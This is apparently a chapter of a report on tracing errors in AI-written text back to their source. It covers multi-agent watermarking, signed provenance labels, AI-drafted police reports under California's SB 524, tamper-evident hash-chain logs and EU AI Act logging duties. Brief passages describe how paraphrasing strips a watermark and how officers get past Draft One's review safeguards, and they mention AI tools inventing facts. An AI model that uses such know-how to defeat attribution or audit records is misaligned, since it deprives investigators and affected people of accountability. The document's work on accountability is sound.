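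Detectors look for traces that an AI system leaves unintentionally in its wording, whereas a watermark is a trace added deliberately as the system writes. Nian and colleagues developed a watermarking method, Implicit Execution Tracing, for cases where several AI agents produce a text together and its log and labels are lost. Each agent has its own key, so the method can in principle identify which agent wrote each passage, as well as whether AI was involved.

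A language model writes one token at a time. At each position it gives every candidate token a score, and tokens with higher scores are more likely to appear. Implicit Execution Tracing changes those scores slightly. The agent's key determines a fixed pattern of small increases and decreases, and the key together with the preceding token determines a shuffled order of the vocabulary. In simplified notation, the new score of a candidate token $v$ at position $j$ is

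$$\tilde{L}_j(v) = L_j(v) + \kappa \cdot \phi_a[\pi_{a,j}(v)]$$

Here $L_j(v)$ is the model's original score, $\pi_{a,j}(v)$ is the token's place in agent $a$'s shuffled order, $\phi_a$ is the agent's pattern, and $\kappa$ sets the strength. For example, after "her daughter", one agent's key might make "visits" a little more likely than "comes", while another agent's key does the reverse. Because the order changes with the preceding token, no single word identifies an agent. Nian and colleagues found no significant loss of accuracy on arithmetic and school mathematics problems.

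To read the signal later, an auditor needs the final text and a registry of every agent's key. The auditor then follows four steps.

1. For each token in the text and each key in the registry, look up whether that key would have favoured the token. The result is $x_j(a) = \phi_a[\pi_{a,j}(y_j)]$, where $y_j$ is the token that actually appeared.
2. Average these values over a window of $w$ tokens, $f(t,a) = \frac{1}{w}\sum_{j=t}^{t+w-1} x_j(a)$, and slide the window along the text. One token is too noisy to reveal anything, but over a longer passage the right key builds up a positive score, while the favoured and disfavoured tokens under a wrong key roughly cancel out.
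3. Track how far the best-scoring key is ahead of the runner-up. This lead tends to shrink where one agent hands over to another, because the window then contains text from both. The auditor adds up the lead's departures from its average, and marks a boundary where the running total is furthest from zero, if it passes a threshold.
4. Assign each segment between two boundaries to the agent whose key scores highest across it.

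With four to six agents, this method assigned between 82% and 87% of tokens to the right agent. Nian and colleagues also adapted two older watermarking schemes by giving each agent a separate key, and these assigned 74% to 84% of tokens correctly. Two language models asked to sort the passages by author without a watermark got less than a third of the tokens right. The registry can also hold the keys of agents that did not contribute to the text. Increasing the number of keys from 4 to 12 lowered accuracy by only 0.3 percentage points.

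Those figures are good for long passages, but many factual errors are a single sentence. The method worked best with a window of 64 tokens, or roughly 50 words. If the clerk had typed the sentence about the daughter into the middle of the tool's summary, the surrounding words would probably have outweighed it, and an auditor would have assigned it to the tool. The tests also contained only AI agents' text. Human writing should score near zero under every key, so an auditor could add a rule for leaving such passages unassigned, but Nian and colleagues didn't test one.

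One study tested whether recovering authorship from a watermark helps identify the agent responsible for a failure. A small language model was given transcripts of failed tasks with the agents' names removed and asked which agent was to blame. It was right at most 4% of the time. With the identities recovered from the watermark, it was right 22% to 24% of the time, compared with 33% to 54% on watermarked transcripts with the names intact. The watermark therefore restored a good part of the accuracy lost by removing the names, but the model still blamed the wrong agent in about three-quarters of cases.

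### Who has to cooperate, and what editing does

Implicit Execution Tracing works only if every agent applies its own key while it writes and a trusted auditor holds the registry. Nian and colleagues assume honest agents and don't consider attempts to remove a signal or forge another agent's.

In the social care case, the provider would have had to build the watermark into its tool before March and let an independent auditor use the key in November. Neither is likely unless a contract or a law requires it. If the clerk had instead used a free chatbot on a phone, the summary would have no registered watermark. An auditor who found no signal could rule out the registered tools, but could not conclude that a person wrote the summary.

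Ordinary editing weakens the watermark signal modestly. Nian and colleagues tested this on a chain of four agents and gave the auditor the true boundaries, so the losses could be larger when the boundaries are unknown. Cutting a quarter of the text reduced token accuracy by 0.6%. Machine translation into French and back reduced it by 2.4%, and into Chinese and back by 5.3%. Replacing 10% of the segments with unwatermarked AI text reduced it by 5.6%. The clerk's corrections, two names and a deleted paragraph, would barely have weakened the signal.

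Heavier rewriting erodes the watermark, because the watermark consists of choices between words and paraphrasing replaces those choices. A clerk who asked a second AI tool to rephrase the whole summary could remove most of the first tool's watermark and still keep the invented daughter. The clerk might only want plainer English, so a missing watermark isn't evidence of concealment.

### Labels that travel with the file

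A provider can also attach a label to the file stating which tool produced it, which version and when. The provider signs the label to protect it. Software computes a code from the label, the content and a private key, and anyone with the matching public key can check whether the label or content has changed since. A valid signature is much stronger evidence than a detector's score because it doesn't rely on a guess about style. The signed label can also lead the investigator to the right log.

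But the label is attached to the file, so the clerk would leave it behind, along with the log, when pasting text into the case file. A watermark would survive the paste. Sending the whole file helps only until somebody edits it. If someone corrects even one name, the content no longer matches the signature, unless the editing program can record the change and sign the new version. Every program between the tool and the case file would need to support this. Software development comes closer to this, since some coding tools add their names to a program's permanent history.

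Copying text out of an AI drafting tool is often the normal way to use it. According to EFF, an American digital rights group, police officers using Draft One can copy the draft into their report, and the original disappears when they close the window. A signed label on that draft would disappear with it. If the police force kept the signed draft, an investigator could compare it with the report word by word and would not need a detector.

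## Separating the machine's words from the person's: AI-drafted police reports

American police officers have used Draft One to draft reports since 2024, and for most of that time the tool discarded its first drafts. California now requires police agencies to keep them. Other agencies have kept only a label or no searchable record, so AI-drafted police reports are an unusually good test of how much each extra record helps trace an error to the AI.

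### How an officer and Draft One write a report

Axon, which sells Draft One, also makes Tasers and leads the American market for police body cameras, according to Mother Jones. According to Axon's *Draft One User Guide* (2026), the camera's audio uploads to Axon's evidence system when an officer stops recording, software transcribes it, and five minutes later the officer can request a draft report.

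1. The officer selects one or more recordings, states the type of incident, the level of the charge and whether there was an arrest, and chooses a length.
2. The officer can respond to suggestions that the tool generates from the transcript, and can type or dictate further details.
3. Draft One writes a narrative from the transcript and those details.
4. The officer inserts the draft into an editor, fills in bracketed gaps where the audio lacked information, corrects mistakes and adds observations.
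5. The officer types their name under a statement that they have reviewed the report in detail and believe it matches their recollection. They then submit it or copy it into another records system.

A variant of ChatGPT writes the narrative, and EFF found that it uses the spoken words but doesn't process the video. If nobody mentions a knife, it won't be in the draft unless the officer adds it.

Agencies can turn on safeguards against careless signing. One inserts absurd sentences, such as one about a spy network of highly trained squirrels, and blocks the report until the officer removes them. Another requires the officer to change a minimum share of the words, set between 10% and 40%. Neither shows that the officer checked the facts. Moving words counts as changing them, so an officer with a 400-word draft could meet a 10% minimum by moving one 40-word sentence. Of the seven departments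 that answered Mother Jones's records requests, six had turned off the features that make officers review the draft, and the seventh, in South Jordan, Utah, let officers bypass the minimum change.

### What the log held in 2025

In July 2025, EFF published an investigation based on Axon's manuals and police agency records. It found that Draft One's log recorded when an officer requested a draft, when the officer signed the notice, and when somebody changed the tool's settings. The log did not include the draft or the officer's edits. Somebody who already had a particular report could learn from the log that AI was involved, but not which sentences the AI wrote.

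Even finding the AI-assisted reports was laborious. EFF found no way for a department to export a list of the reports Draft One had drafted or the officers who had used it. A reviewer might have to open every officer's log, which in a large department could mean thousands of logs. Axon, however, had its own internal tracking data. When a journalist asked the police in Frederick, Colorado, for their AI-assisted reports in 2024, an Axon representative first explained that the software had no filter for them, and Axon then exported the data from its internal tracking.

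The 2026 guide describes a usage report that covers all of an agency's users, so counting has become easier. The log now also shows some attempts to get around the rules. For example, if an agency blocks Draft One for felonies and an officer changes the charge level to get a draft, the log shows both requests.

An officer may have used the draft even if the signature is missing. According to the guide, officers can copy up to half of the draft, 250 characters at a time, before the software asks them to sign. The log would show the request for the draft, but an investigator who searched only for signatures would miss the report.

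### Why Axon did not keep the draft

At a roundtable on the product, somebody asked Axon's senior product manager for generative AI whether anyone could later see which parts of a report the AI had suggested. The manager replied that Axon didn't store the original draft, "by design", because "the last thing we want to do is create more disclosure headaches" for police and prosecutors. "Disclosure" here means handing evidence to the other side, not telling readers about AI use. The manager added that customers wouldn't have to worry about extra copies.

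These are real drawbacks. Eric Atstupenas, the lawyer for an association of Massachusetts police chiefs, warned a conference in October 2026 that drafts, prompts and logs could all become relevant in criminal and civil cases. Police1's *AI can write the police report. But who defends it in court?* reports the talk and notes that a difference between the draft and the final report could matter a great deal if it favours the defendant. A prosecutor might therefore find the drafts a burden, but their possible value to the defence is also the best reason to keep them. The worry about copies is stronger, because police reports contain sensitive details about victims and witnesses, but an agency could keep the draft in the same protected system as the report.

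Axon also argues that the officer is responsible for the report. An executive in its justice division compared Draft One to a word processor, since nobody requires an officer who types a report to save every version. Noah Spitzer-Williams of Axon said in Gov1's *Can AI help police do their jobs?* that "the officer owns the final words of the report". EFF replies that a typed report has one author throughout, whereas Draft One's output comes from Axon and the final version from the officer, so it thinks these should count as two records.

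EFF has the stronger argument about authorship. Discarding Draft One's output destroys the only direct evidence of who wrote what, whereas an officer who overwrites a typed draft destroys only their own earlier wording. Axon's principle is a workable way to assign responsibility, because the officer signs in both cases, but it doesn't establish which words the officer wrote.

The difference matters most when somebody accuses an officer of lying. EFF points out that if testimony contradicts the report, the officer can blame the AI for the discrepancy, and Draft One's design made that hard to disprove. A signed acknowledgement weakens this excuse but doesn't remove it, because carelessly approving a false sentence is less serious than inventing one. The missing draft can also hurt honest officers. An officer who overlooked the tool's mistake and is accused of inventing a threat has no document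 to prove what happened.

### Two agencies asked for the same list

EFF used public records laws to request AI-assisted reports from police agencies. The Palm Beach County Sheriff's Office in Florida, which puts a notice of AI use at the bottom of each one, searched for the words "draft one" and found more than 3,000 reports from December 2024 to March 2025. The police in Lafayette, Indiana, one of the first departments to try the tool, replied that they couldn't create a list because the reports were not searchable.

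The two agencies used the same product, and the main difference was one setting. In May 2024, Axon told Lafayette that reports would carry a notice of AI use by default but that the department could easily turn it off, according to emails obtained by Mother Jones. The department turned it off. Two months later, a Lafayette captain wrote to Axon, "I can almost guarantee reports have been used in plea deals." When Mother Jones asked which ones, the department could not find any list of cases. A defendant who pleaded guilty because of one of those reports may never learn that AI helped write it.

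A one-sentence label therefore gave Palm Beach a way to find its AI-assisted reports. If Axon announced that a version of the tool had been mistranscribing negatives, the sheriff's office could pull the affected reports, whereas Lafayette would have had to search officer by officer. The keyword count is probably incomplete because, according to Axon's guide, officers can delete an automatic header or footer before copying the text. The label also didn't show which sentences the tool had written in any of the 3,000 reports.

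### What California's law requires

Utah was the first state to legislate. Its SB 180, passed in 2025, requires a label like Palm Beach's on any police record written wholly or partly by generative AI. The author must also certify that they checked the record for accuracy. California went further with SB 524, which took effect on 1 January 2026 as section 13663 of the state's Penal Code. The state's public defenders sponsored the bill, and police chiefs and a police union lobby opposed it.

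Two published summaries of the California law differ from the enacted text, in AGORA's *California SB 524*, on what agencies must keep. LCW's *SB 524 — Creates Recordkeeping Requirements for AI-Assisted Police Reports* (2025), a law firm's note to public agencies, tells them to retain all drafts and record who made edits. Police1's *San Diego PD prohibits use of AI in report writing* also includes the editor's identity. Both descriptions match the bill as introduced in February 2025, in the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 524* (2025).

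| | Bill as introduced | Law as enacted |
|---|---|---|
| Drafts to keep | All drafts before the final report | Only the first draft, "produced solely by artificial intelligence" |
| Changes to the AI's text | The program must keep all of them | No duty to keep them |
| Audit trail | Who used AI, who changed the report, the video used | Who used AI, the video and audio used |
| Who keeps the audit trail | The program | The agency |
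| Label naming the program | On each page | On each page or within the body of the text |
| Officer's signature | Not mentioned | Required, verifying that the officer reviewed the report and that its facts are true |

Both versions require the records to be kept as long as the final report. PORAC, the police union lobby, told KVPR (*New state law requires additional safeguards when police use generative AI*, 2025) that it had pushed for the narrower version because keeping every draft would burden short-staffed forces and expose them to broad liability.

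Investigators lost less from the narrowing than the table might suggest. Anyone can see the net effect of the edits by comparing the first draft with the final report. But without an edit history, they can't tell who made each change, which matters if a supervisor altered the report after the officer edited it. They also can't tell whether an added paragraph was typed by hand or pasted from another AI tool.

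The law is also limited by its definitions, which cover systems that draft a narrative from camera recordings and systems that turn an officer's dictated report into an AI-enhanced narrative. An officer who types rough notes into a general chatbot and asks for a polished report seems to fall outside both. According to Police1, evidence emerged in litigation over immigration enforcement in Chicago that at least one federal agent had used ChatGPT in preparing a use-of-force report.

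The law also provides that a draft is not an officer's statement. Without this rule, a defence lawyer could treat every correction as the officer changing their story. The draft is still available as evidence of what the tool wrote.

### How agencies and Axon have complied

The bill's author, Senator Jesse Arreguín, argued that its requirements would be easy to meet. In the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 524* (2025), an analysis of the bill, he describes footers, audit trails and saved recordings as features that products already have. He does not list saving the first draft, which Draft One could not do at the time. When the governor signed the bill, EFF concluded that Draft One would have to change, officers would have to save the drafts themselves, or departments would have to stop using it.

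Axon's guide describes a new feature, due for release in December 2025, that stores the original narrative before the officer edits it. An administrator can download the originals as plain text, and the log records each download and deletion. The software adds the absurd sentences about squirrels after the AI has finished, so they are not in the stored copy and won't confuse anyone comparing the versions. The software does not save later edited versions, and the enacted law allows this.

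The setting is off by default. Axon says it didn't want to store drafts automatically before agencies had updated their policies. A California agency that uses Draft One and never turns the setting on will break the law with each new report, unless officers save the drafts another way.

A second setting deletes the draft when the agency deletes the recordings it was based on. If an agency keeps footage of minor incidents for one year and reports for seven, it would lose the draft six years before the report. Axon's guide warns agencies in this position not to use the setting. The guide also warns that if an agency using Axon's records system partly seals an incident and redacts the narrative, the software deletes the whole original draft. An agency that wants to keep the draft must download it first.

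Fresno's police told KVPR in October 2025 that Draft One already produced the required audit trail, and that they were working with Axon on storing the first draft and printing the notice on every page. Other agencies complied with the law by not using the tools. The San Diego Police Department (2025) noted in a December order that it needed a policy whether or not it used AI, and said officers could not use any AI program for reports because it had approved none. That may change, since the department asked for information about report-writing software in July 2026, with an estimated contract value of $500,000 to $3 million, according to the Los Angeles Times' *San Diego looks at using AI to help officers write police reports* (2026).

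The El Segundo Police Department, a small force near Los Angeles, issued a training bulletin that is harder to interpret, *Use of Artificial Intelligence in Police Reports* (2026). It reproduces the legal label with the name of an approved program, Centerline AI, then explains at length why officers should not use AI to write narratives. It sets out the rules on labels and signatures but doesn't mention keeping the first draft. An officer trained only on the bulletin would know how to disclose AI use, but not that the law also requires keeping the draft as evidence of who wrote what.

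The much larger Los Angeles County Sheriff's Department did better. Its *Law Enforcement use of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2025) correctly lists the first draft and the audit trail, though a detailed policy is still to come. The Los Angeles Police Department has a $235 million deal with Axon that includes a tool for drafting summaries from body-camera audio. When a member of the Police Commission raised concerns about bias in AI-assisted reports, the department's chief information officer responded that officers are required to review the reports before submitting them.

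These policies and settings show that compliance is possible. They don't show how many California agencies now keep the first drafts, and an agency might not discover that a draft is missing until a court asks for it.

### A label without a draft

Two orders from Maricopa County, Arizona, in November 2026 show what can happen when a court receives only a label saying that AI was used. In the first case, a state trooper arrested a driver on 29 October for drunk driving at more than 100 miles per hour. The arrest narrative ended with a notice that the trooper had used Truleo AI, a rival to Draft One, and that all facts were "based solely on the officer's account". ABC15's *Court releases DUI suspect after AI-generated police report* reports that Commissioner Daniel Fenzel, a judicial officer at the county's Superior Court, had to decide whether there was probable cause, meaning reasonable grounds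 to believe that the driver had committed the offences. He wrote that the officer's original account was not included and that he had no information about the nature and extent of the AI's contribution. He was therefore "unable to meaningfully weigh" whether an AI had written the allegations, and he released the driver.

Pereira and Watts report in *AI in arrest report prompts judge to release DUI suspect* that Fenzel noted the case could still go forward after the release. The court scheduled an arraignment for 12 November. Raul Garcia, who represents the trooper's department, said in a statement that the trooper "remains the author of the report" and must check every draft against the body-camera footage. That is also Axon's principle, but it didn't help Fenzel, who wanted to know where the allegations came from before relying on them.

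The second order is weaker evidence for the importance of records, because missing information about the AI's contribution didn't change the result. Police in the town of Gilbert had used Draft One for a report on a domestic disturbance, which carried a label and a signed statement of review. ABC15 reports that Fenzel found no probable cause for the most serious charge, aggravated assault, for a reason unrelated to AI. The narrative recorded no specific threats and no movement towards the alleged victim, so it didn't show that anyone reasonably feared imminent injury. He did find probable cause for the lesser charges, but wrote that the weight of the evidence was limited because he had so little information about what the AI had contributed.

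Gilbert's police say they know of no other commissioner in the county who has raised these concerns. Fenzel's first order is also open to criticism. The trooper's narrative gave specific observations, including the smell of alcohol and open containers in the car, and courts ordinarily accept an officer's signed account without asking how it was written. The order also gives officers a reason not to disclose AI use, since Fenzel would presumably not have questioned an identical narrative without the label. Journal authors who fear that disclosing AI use will count against them have the same incentive.

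Still, Fenzel identified a real gap. Utah's law would not have closed it, because it requires a notice and a certification, which are roughly what he already had in the Gilbert case. California's law would have helped only indirectly, because it requires the agency to keep the first draft but not to file it with the report. A commissioner at a first hearing might still see only the label, but the prosecutor could obtain the draft and bring it to the next hearing.

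Two days before the Gilbert arrest, the county's prosecutors tried instead to improve the label by sending police agencies a sample notice. In it, the officer declares that AI served "solely as an administrative writing aid" for grammar, organisation and clarity, and that the officer supplied all the facts. The notice gives a court more detail, but an officer who used Draft One normally could hardly sign it truthfully, because the tool takes most of its facts from the recording and writes the narrative itself. If officers paste the same wording into every report, courts will learn as little from it as readers learn from the stock statement in the 95 conference papers.

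Some prosecutors have simply refused all AI-assisted narratives. The prosecutor's office in King County, Washington, which includes Seattle, did so in 2024, and Connecticut's prosecutors imposed a moratorium. If officers obey, there is no need to separate the AI's words from theirs. But if an officer uses AI anyway, there will be no label or saved draft to show it, and police supervisors did no better than chance at spotting AI-assisted reports.

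### Comparing the draft, the report and the recording

Suppose an officer in California responds to a quarrel between two neighbours over a broken fence, and the agency keeps all the records the law requires. Months later, a lawyer for one of the neighbours compares the recording, the first draft and the final report.

| Recording | First draft | Final report | What the comparison shows |
|---|---|---|---|
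| The woman says, "He never hit me" | She said that he hit her | Same as the draft | The tool wrote the error and the officer kept it |
| The man gives his house number as 14 | 14 | 41 | The officer's version introduced the error |
| The man says he could kill for a coffee | He threatened to kill somebody | Sentence deleted | The tool wrote the error and the officer's version removed it |
| A witness says the fence was already broken last week | Nothing | Nothing | The tool left it out and the officer did not restore it |
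| Nobody mentions a smell of alcohol | Nothing | The man smelled of alcohol | The officer's version added it, and audio cannot confirm it |
| Nobody mentions a raised fist | The man raised his fist | Same as the draft | Either the tool invented it or the officer supplied it before drafting |

The retained draft is most valuable for the first three rows. With only the recording and the final report, the lawyer would know that the woman's words and the house number were wrong, but not that the tool had introduced one mistake and the officer the other. The coffee remark would leave no trace, though a regulator might still want to know about it because the next officer may not catch a similar mistake.

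At a 2025 hearing, a health worker told California legislators that an AI tool had made a similar mistake, describing an HIV-positive patient as an intravenous drug user after the patient mentioned pine needles in the yard. The Assembly committee used this example to rebut an Oklahoma City detective, who had defended AI-drafted police reports on the grounds that everything in them "was heard". These tools infer a narrative from the audio, so they can add a false claim even when, as with "needles", the word that prompted it was spoken.

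The omission about the fence is easy to miss because people comparing documents look at the words that are there. Neither the draft nor the report contains a false sentence about the fence, but the missing remark could clear the man, and only someone who listens to the recording will find it.

The raised fist shows a weakness in the records that Axon's recent changes may have made more common. Let $R$ be the set of statements that the recording supports, $N$ the details that the officer typed or dictated before the tool wrote anything, $D$ the statements in the first draft and $F$ those in the final report. The tool's inventions that survived into the report are

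$$(F \cap D) \setminus (R \cup N)$$

These are the statements found in both the draft and the report but in neither the recording nor the officer's details. According to Axon's guide, the software does not store what the officer typed or dictated. The lawyer can therefore work out only $(F \cap D) \setminus R$, which mixes the tool's inventions with the officer's own observations. The log does record whether the officer supplied any details. If the officer supplied none, the tool probably invented the fist, although a department that uses Axon's own records system should also check the report's other fields, because the tool draws on those too. If the officer did supply details, the lawyer cannot tell from the first draft whether the fist came from the officer or the tool. The law's phrase "produced solely by artificial intelligence" fits the wording of such a draft better than its facts,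 some of which may have come from the officer.

The first error in the table is the hardest to assign. The comparison proves that the tool turned "He never hit me" into an accusation and that the officer signed it. The officer may have skipped the sentence, read it and trusted the tool, or read it and come to remember the conversation that way. A dishonest officer could also have noticed the mistake and left it in because it supported the arrest. The three documents would be identical in every case. Edits elsewhere in the report show that the officer worked on the text, but not that he or she read this line.

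Atstupenas thinks that trust builds with experience. Officers may check their first few drafts line by line against the recording, then stop reading closely after dozens of accurate ones. A department could look for this by comparing how much an officer changed in early and recent drafts, although fewer edits might also mean that the tool had improved. In the fence case, the lawyer would have to question the officer, who might not remember months later.

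The comparison can help a little in working out what the false accusation caused. The officer requested the draft after the incident, so if the arrest had already happened by then, the accusation cannot have caused it. The accusation could still have influenced the prosecutor who chose the charge or the judge who set bail, but finding out would also require their records.

The three documents also don't show why the tool dropped the word "never". The transcription software may have missed it when the woman spoke over a barking dog, or the language model may have left it out despite an accurate transcript. To find out which, the lawyer would need the transcript as it stood when the tool wrote the draft.

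## What a log must record, and for how long

A transcript of the drafting, or any other record that might explain an error, will exist months later only if somebody decided beforehand that the tool should save it. People who design logs therefore have to anticipate what an investigator will ask.

Ojewale and colleagues (2026) propose an audit trail that covers a system's whole life, from the choice of a model to the handling of incidents. Mahale (2026), in *Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions*, lists what a record must contain before anybody can rerun a single decision with one step changed. For the social care case with the invented daughter, these proposals suggest a log like the one below.

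| What the log records | Example from the home visit | What nobody can establish without it |
|---|---|---|
| Source material | The recording and its transcript | Whether anyone mentioned a daughter |
| System instructions | A template with a heading for family support | Whether the template pushed the tool to fill a gap |
| Model version and settings | The exact release and how much randomness it used | Which other summaries came from the same faulty version |
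| Retrieved documents | Earlier case notes that the tool consulted | Whether the daughter came from an old or misfiled note |
| Tool calls and results | A search of the client database and its result | Whether the tool looked up the wrong person |
| Output | The summary before any edits | Whether the tool or the clerk introduced the daughter |
| Edits and approvals | Two corrected names, a cut paragraph, a sign-off | Who changed the text and who accepted it |
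| Identifiers | A number shared by the log and the case file | Which log entries belong to this summary |

### Details that are easy to leave out

The system instructions can affect who is responsible, because the council may have written the template and the provider the rest of the software. Atiku, Owolanke and Olakotan (2026), in *Evaluation of Socio‐Technical Mechanisms Shaping AI Scribe Documentation Failures*, analysed 162 Reddit threads from clinicians' forums about AI scribes, which write medical notes from consultations. Contributors linked problems to rigid templates, among other conditions. These are unverified accounts from people who chose to post, but an AI could plausibly invent an answer when a template heading has to be filled in.

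A product name isn't enough to identify the model, because providers can update the software without renaming it. Mahale also wants the log to identify the hardware and software that ran the model. In a Thinking Machines Lab test that Mahale cites, 1,000 runs of the same prompt produced 80 different outputs with the randomness set to zero, because the load on the server affected the calculations. If a rerun of the March recording produces no mention of a daughter, an investigator needs to know whether the setup has changed before drawing conclusions from the result.

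When a tool chooses words at random, Mahale proposes deriving each random choice from a recorded key, so that a rerun can repeat them. This adds almost no overhead if the designers include it from the start, but nobody can add it to a past case.

For each retrieved document, the log should include a saved copy or version number and the time the tool read it. If the council corrects the client's earlier notes in June, an investigator who reads them in November will see different text from what the tool read in March. The log should also record whether each tool call changed anything outside the system, because an investigator can safely repeat a database search but not a call that cancels a meal delivery.

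Approving the tool for home visits and accepting one summary are separate decisions, so they need separate entries. In the design by Ojewale and colleagues, an approval entry records who decided, why, what the decision covers, any conditions and the supporting evidence. If the council had approved the tool only on condition that staff check summaries against the recording, this entry would show that the clerk's shortcut broke a rule.

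Identifiers are the easiest field to overlook. The standard fields in that design identify the model, the dataset and the deployment, but not the finished document, so a council would have to add the case file number itself. If several companies supply parts of the tool, Mahale wants all of them to record a common identifier, and wants the documentation to name who holds each part of the log. Without these identifiers, the provider might have a complete record of thousands of summaries but be unable to tell which one reached this client's file.

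### When the recording is gone

AI scribes show how much an investigator loses when the source recording is gone. *Beyond human ears* (Topaz, Peltonen and Zhang, 2025) reports that about 30% of physician practices use them. Reported error rates are around 1% to 3%, though studies count errors differently. The errors include missing symptoms, statements attributed to the wrong speaker and records of examinations that never took place.

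Suppose a clinic sets its AI scribe to delete each recording once the doctor signs the note. Topaz and colleagues describe how older speech-recognition software wrote "no vascular flow" instead of "normal vascular flow", which led to an unnecessary procedure. If a modern scribe made the same mistake, anyone with the recording could hear "normal" and trace the error to the transcription.

An investigator who had only the transcript and the note would find "no vascular flow" in both. This would rule out the language model that wrote the note as the source of the error, but the investigator still couldn't tell whether the transcription software made the error or the doctor misspoke. If the clinic had deleted the transcript too, the language model and the doctor's own editing would also be possible causes. A scan might prove that the blood flow was normal, which would be enough to correct the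 patient's treatment but not to trace the error.

Omissions are even harder to investigate without a source. In a small study of home nursing that Topaz and colleagues cite, about half of the problems nurses and patients discussed never reached the patient's record. A symptom's absence from a note is therefore poor evidence that the patient didn't mention it. A recording would show whether the patient did. But if a note describes an examination that can't be heard on the recording, that doesn't prove the scribe invented it, because a doctor can examine a patient without talking.

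Deleting recordings may also affect some patients more than others. Topaz and colleagues report that speech recognition is less accurate for Black patients than for white patients. If so, Black patients are more likely to need the recording to challenge a note.

Clinics still have good reasons to delete recordings. Consultations are among the most private conversations people have, and Topaz and colleagues warn that companies may use the recordings to develop products that patients never agreed to support. A clinic can deal with that risk more directly by forbidding reuse in its contract, restricting access, and deleting recordings after a fixed period that allows for disputes. Some products, such as Amazon's HealthScribe, link the note to the relevant parts of the transcript. These links help a doctor check the note before signing it, but they help a later investigator only if the clinic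 keeps the transcript.

### Showing that nobody changed the log

A provider accused of causing harm may control the log that would prove it. Du and Chen (2026), in *Audita*, point out that ordinary debugging logs don't establish who wrote an entry, what order the entries were made in, or whether any are missing. Either side in a dispute can therefore challenge them.

A common safeguard is a hash chain. A hash is a short code that software calculates from a piece of data. Changing one character of the data produces a different code, and finding other data with the same code is practically impossible. In a chain, the software calculates each entry's code from the entry itself and the code before it. For three entries $e_1$, $e_2$ and $e_3$,

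$$h_1 = H(\text{start}, e_1), \qquad h_2 = H(h_1, e_2), \qquad h_3 = H(h_2, e_3)$$

Here $H$ is the hash function and "start" is a fixed value. The log of the home visit might look like this, with invented three-character codes in place of the much longer real ones.

| Entry | Event | Previous code | Own code |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10:02, the tool receives the recording | start | 7a1 |
| 2 | 10:05, the tool produces a summary that mentions a daughter | 7a1 | c04 |
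| 3 | 10:31, the clerk accepts the summary | c04 | 5e9 |

Suppose somebody at the provider removes the mention of the daughter from entry 2 in November. An auditor who recalculates that entry's code gets b86 instead of c04. If the provider replaces c04 with b86 in entry 2, that entry passes the check, but the chain breaks at entry 3, which still lists c04 as the previous code. Deleting entry 2 would break the chain at the same place.

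The provider could also recalculate entry 3, which would make the whole altered chain consistent. Or it could delete entry 3, because the first two entries form a valid chain without it. To catch either change, somebody outside the provider must hold the original final code, 5e9. For example, the provider could send the council the latest code every night. Ojewale and colleagues write that an auditor can replay the chain to confirm that nobody has altered or cut short the log. That is true only with an outside copy or a comparable safeguard, and they suggest external timestamping and digital signatures as stronger options.

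Even a protected chain doesn't show that an entry was true when the system made it. If a colleague accepted the summary on the clerk's login, entry 3 would name the wrong person, and the chain would preserve that mistake. It also doesn't show that the system logged every event. The clerk might have asked a free chatbot to rephrase a paragraph between 10:05 and 10:31, and the three codes would still match.

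Du and Chen offer a partial remedy for missing entries. In their system, designed for groups of AI agents and robots, every message carries its author's signature and refers to the earlier messages it acts on. If someone deletes one of those earlier messages, the reference to it reveals the gap. This doesn't help with an event that no entry mentions, and Du and Chen accept that an auditor who has only the record can't see influence outside the recorded channel.

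Some logs store hashes in place of the text to protect privacy. The demonstration software by Ojewale and colleagues does this for requests and responses, with an optional short preview. If the council still had a copy of the first draft, it could use the hash to prove that the copy was genuine, but it could not tell from the hash alone whether the draft mentioned a daughter. The full text has to exist somewhere, and Ojewale and colleagues suggest keeping it in a separate log with stricter access.

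### What the EU AI Act will require

Article 12 of the AI Act requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their life. Providers (under Article 19) and deployers (under Article 26(6)) must keep the logs under their control for at least six months. Mahale notes that Article 18 requires providers to keep the technical documentation, which describes the system in general, for ten years. That is twenty times the minimum period for the logs, which record what the system did.

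None of these duties applies yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the AI Act in July, moved their start from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as credit scoring. For AI in certain products that EU safety law already covers, the date is 2 August 2028. The regulation's preamble cites delays in preparing technical standards and setting up national authorities. The wording of Articles 12, 18, 19 and 26 has not changed. Du and Chen describe the logging duty as already in force, but the postponement has made that incorrect.

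Some systems will be exempt for longer. Under the amended Article 111(2), if a high-risk system is already on the market before the duties start, the Act applies to it only if its design later changes significantly. The exemption applies to the type and model, so a company could buy a new copy in 2029 of a product first sold in 2027 and still have no duty to keep its logs. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

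The Act also specifies little about what a log should contain. Article 12 ties the contents to three purposes: identifying situations where the system may present a risk, monitoring by the provider after sale, and monitoring by the deployer. It sets minimum contents only for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd. Mahale argues that a provider could serve all three purposes and still be unable to say which step determined a disputed decision. For example, a log of error warnings and daily totals might be enough for monitoring without containing the text of any summary. Article 12 refers to traceability, so a regulator could read it more strictly, but the Act doesn't define that word.

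A technical standard could settle the matter, because a provider that follows an officially recognised one is presumed to comply with the Act. But the Commission requested only that the logging standard cover the elements in Article 12. The resulting draft from the European standards bodies is CEN-CENELEC's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), or prEN 18229-1. Its headings largely follow the Act's three purposes, with further clauses on retention, log protection and privacy. The most specific headings again concern remote biometric identification. Providers can buy the draft for €90.50 or more, according to DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), the German standards body's sales page, although Mahale describes drafts at this stage as not public.

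The consultation on the draft ran until 20 August 2026, so the text may still change. The draft also relies on an international standard for AI logging, which the catalogue entry for CEN-CENELEC's *prEN ISO/IEC 24970* (2025) lists for publication on 14 June 2027. Providers would then have less than six months to apply the standard before the first duties start.

Some related duties kept their original date. Since 2 August 2026, according to Mahale, people have had a right to an explanation of certain AI-assisted decisions, and providers have had to investigate the causes of serious incidents. Until it has informed the authorities, a provider may not alter the system in ways that could affect a later evaluation of those causes. Yet the AI Act doesn't currently require anyone to have kept a log for these investigations, and Article 111(2) may exempt older systems from the investigations too.

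### A harm that surfaces after nine months

Suppose a town in the EU buys a tool like the council's. The tool counts as high-risk and first goes on sale in January 2028. Both the town and the provider keep logs for the minimum period.

| Date | Event | State of the records |
|---|---|---|
| 10 January 2028 | The provider puts the tool on the market | The ten years for documentation begin |
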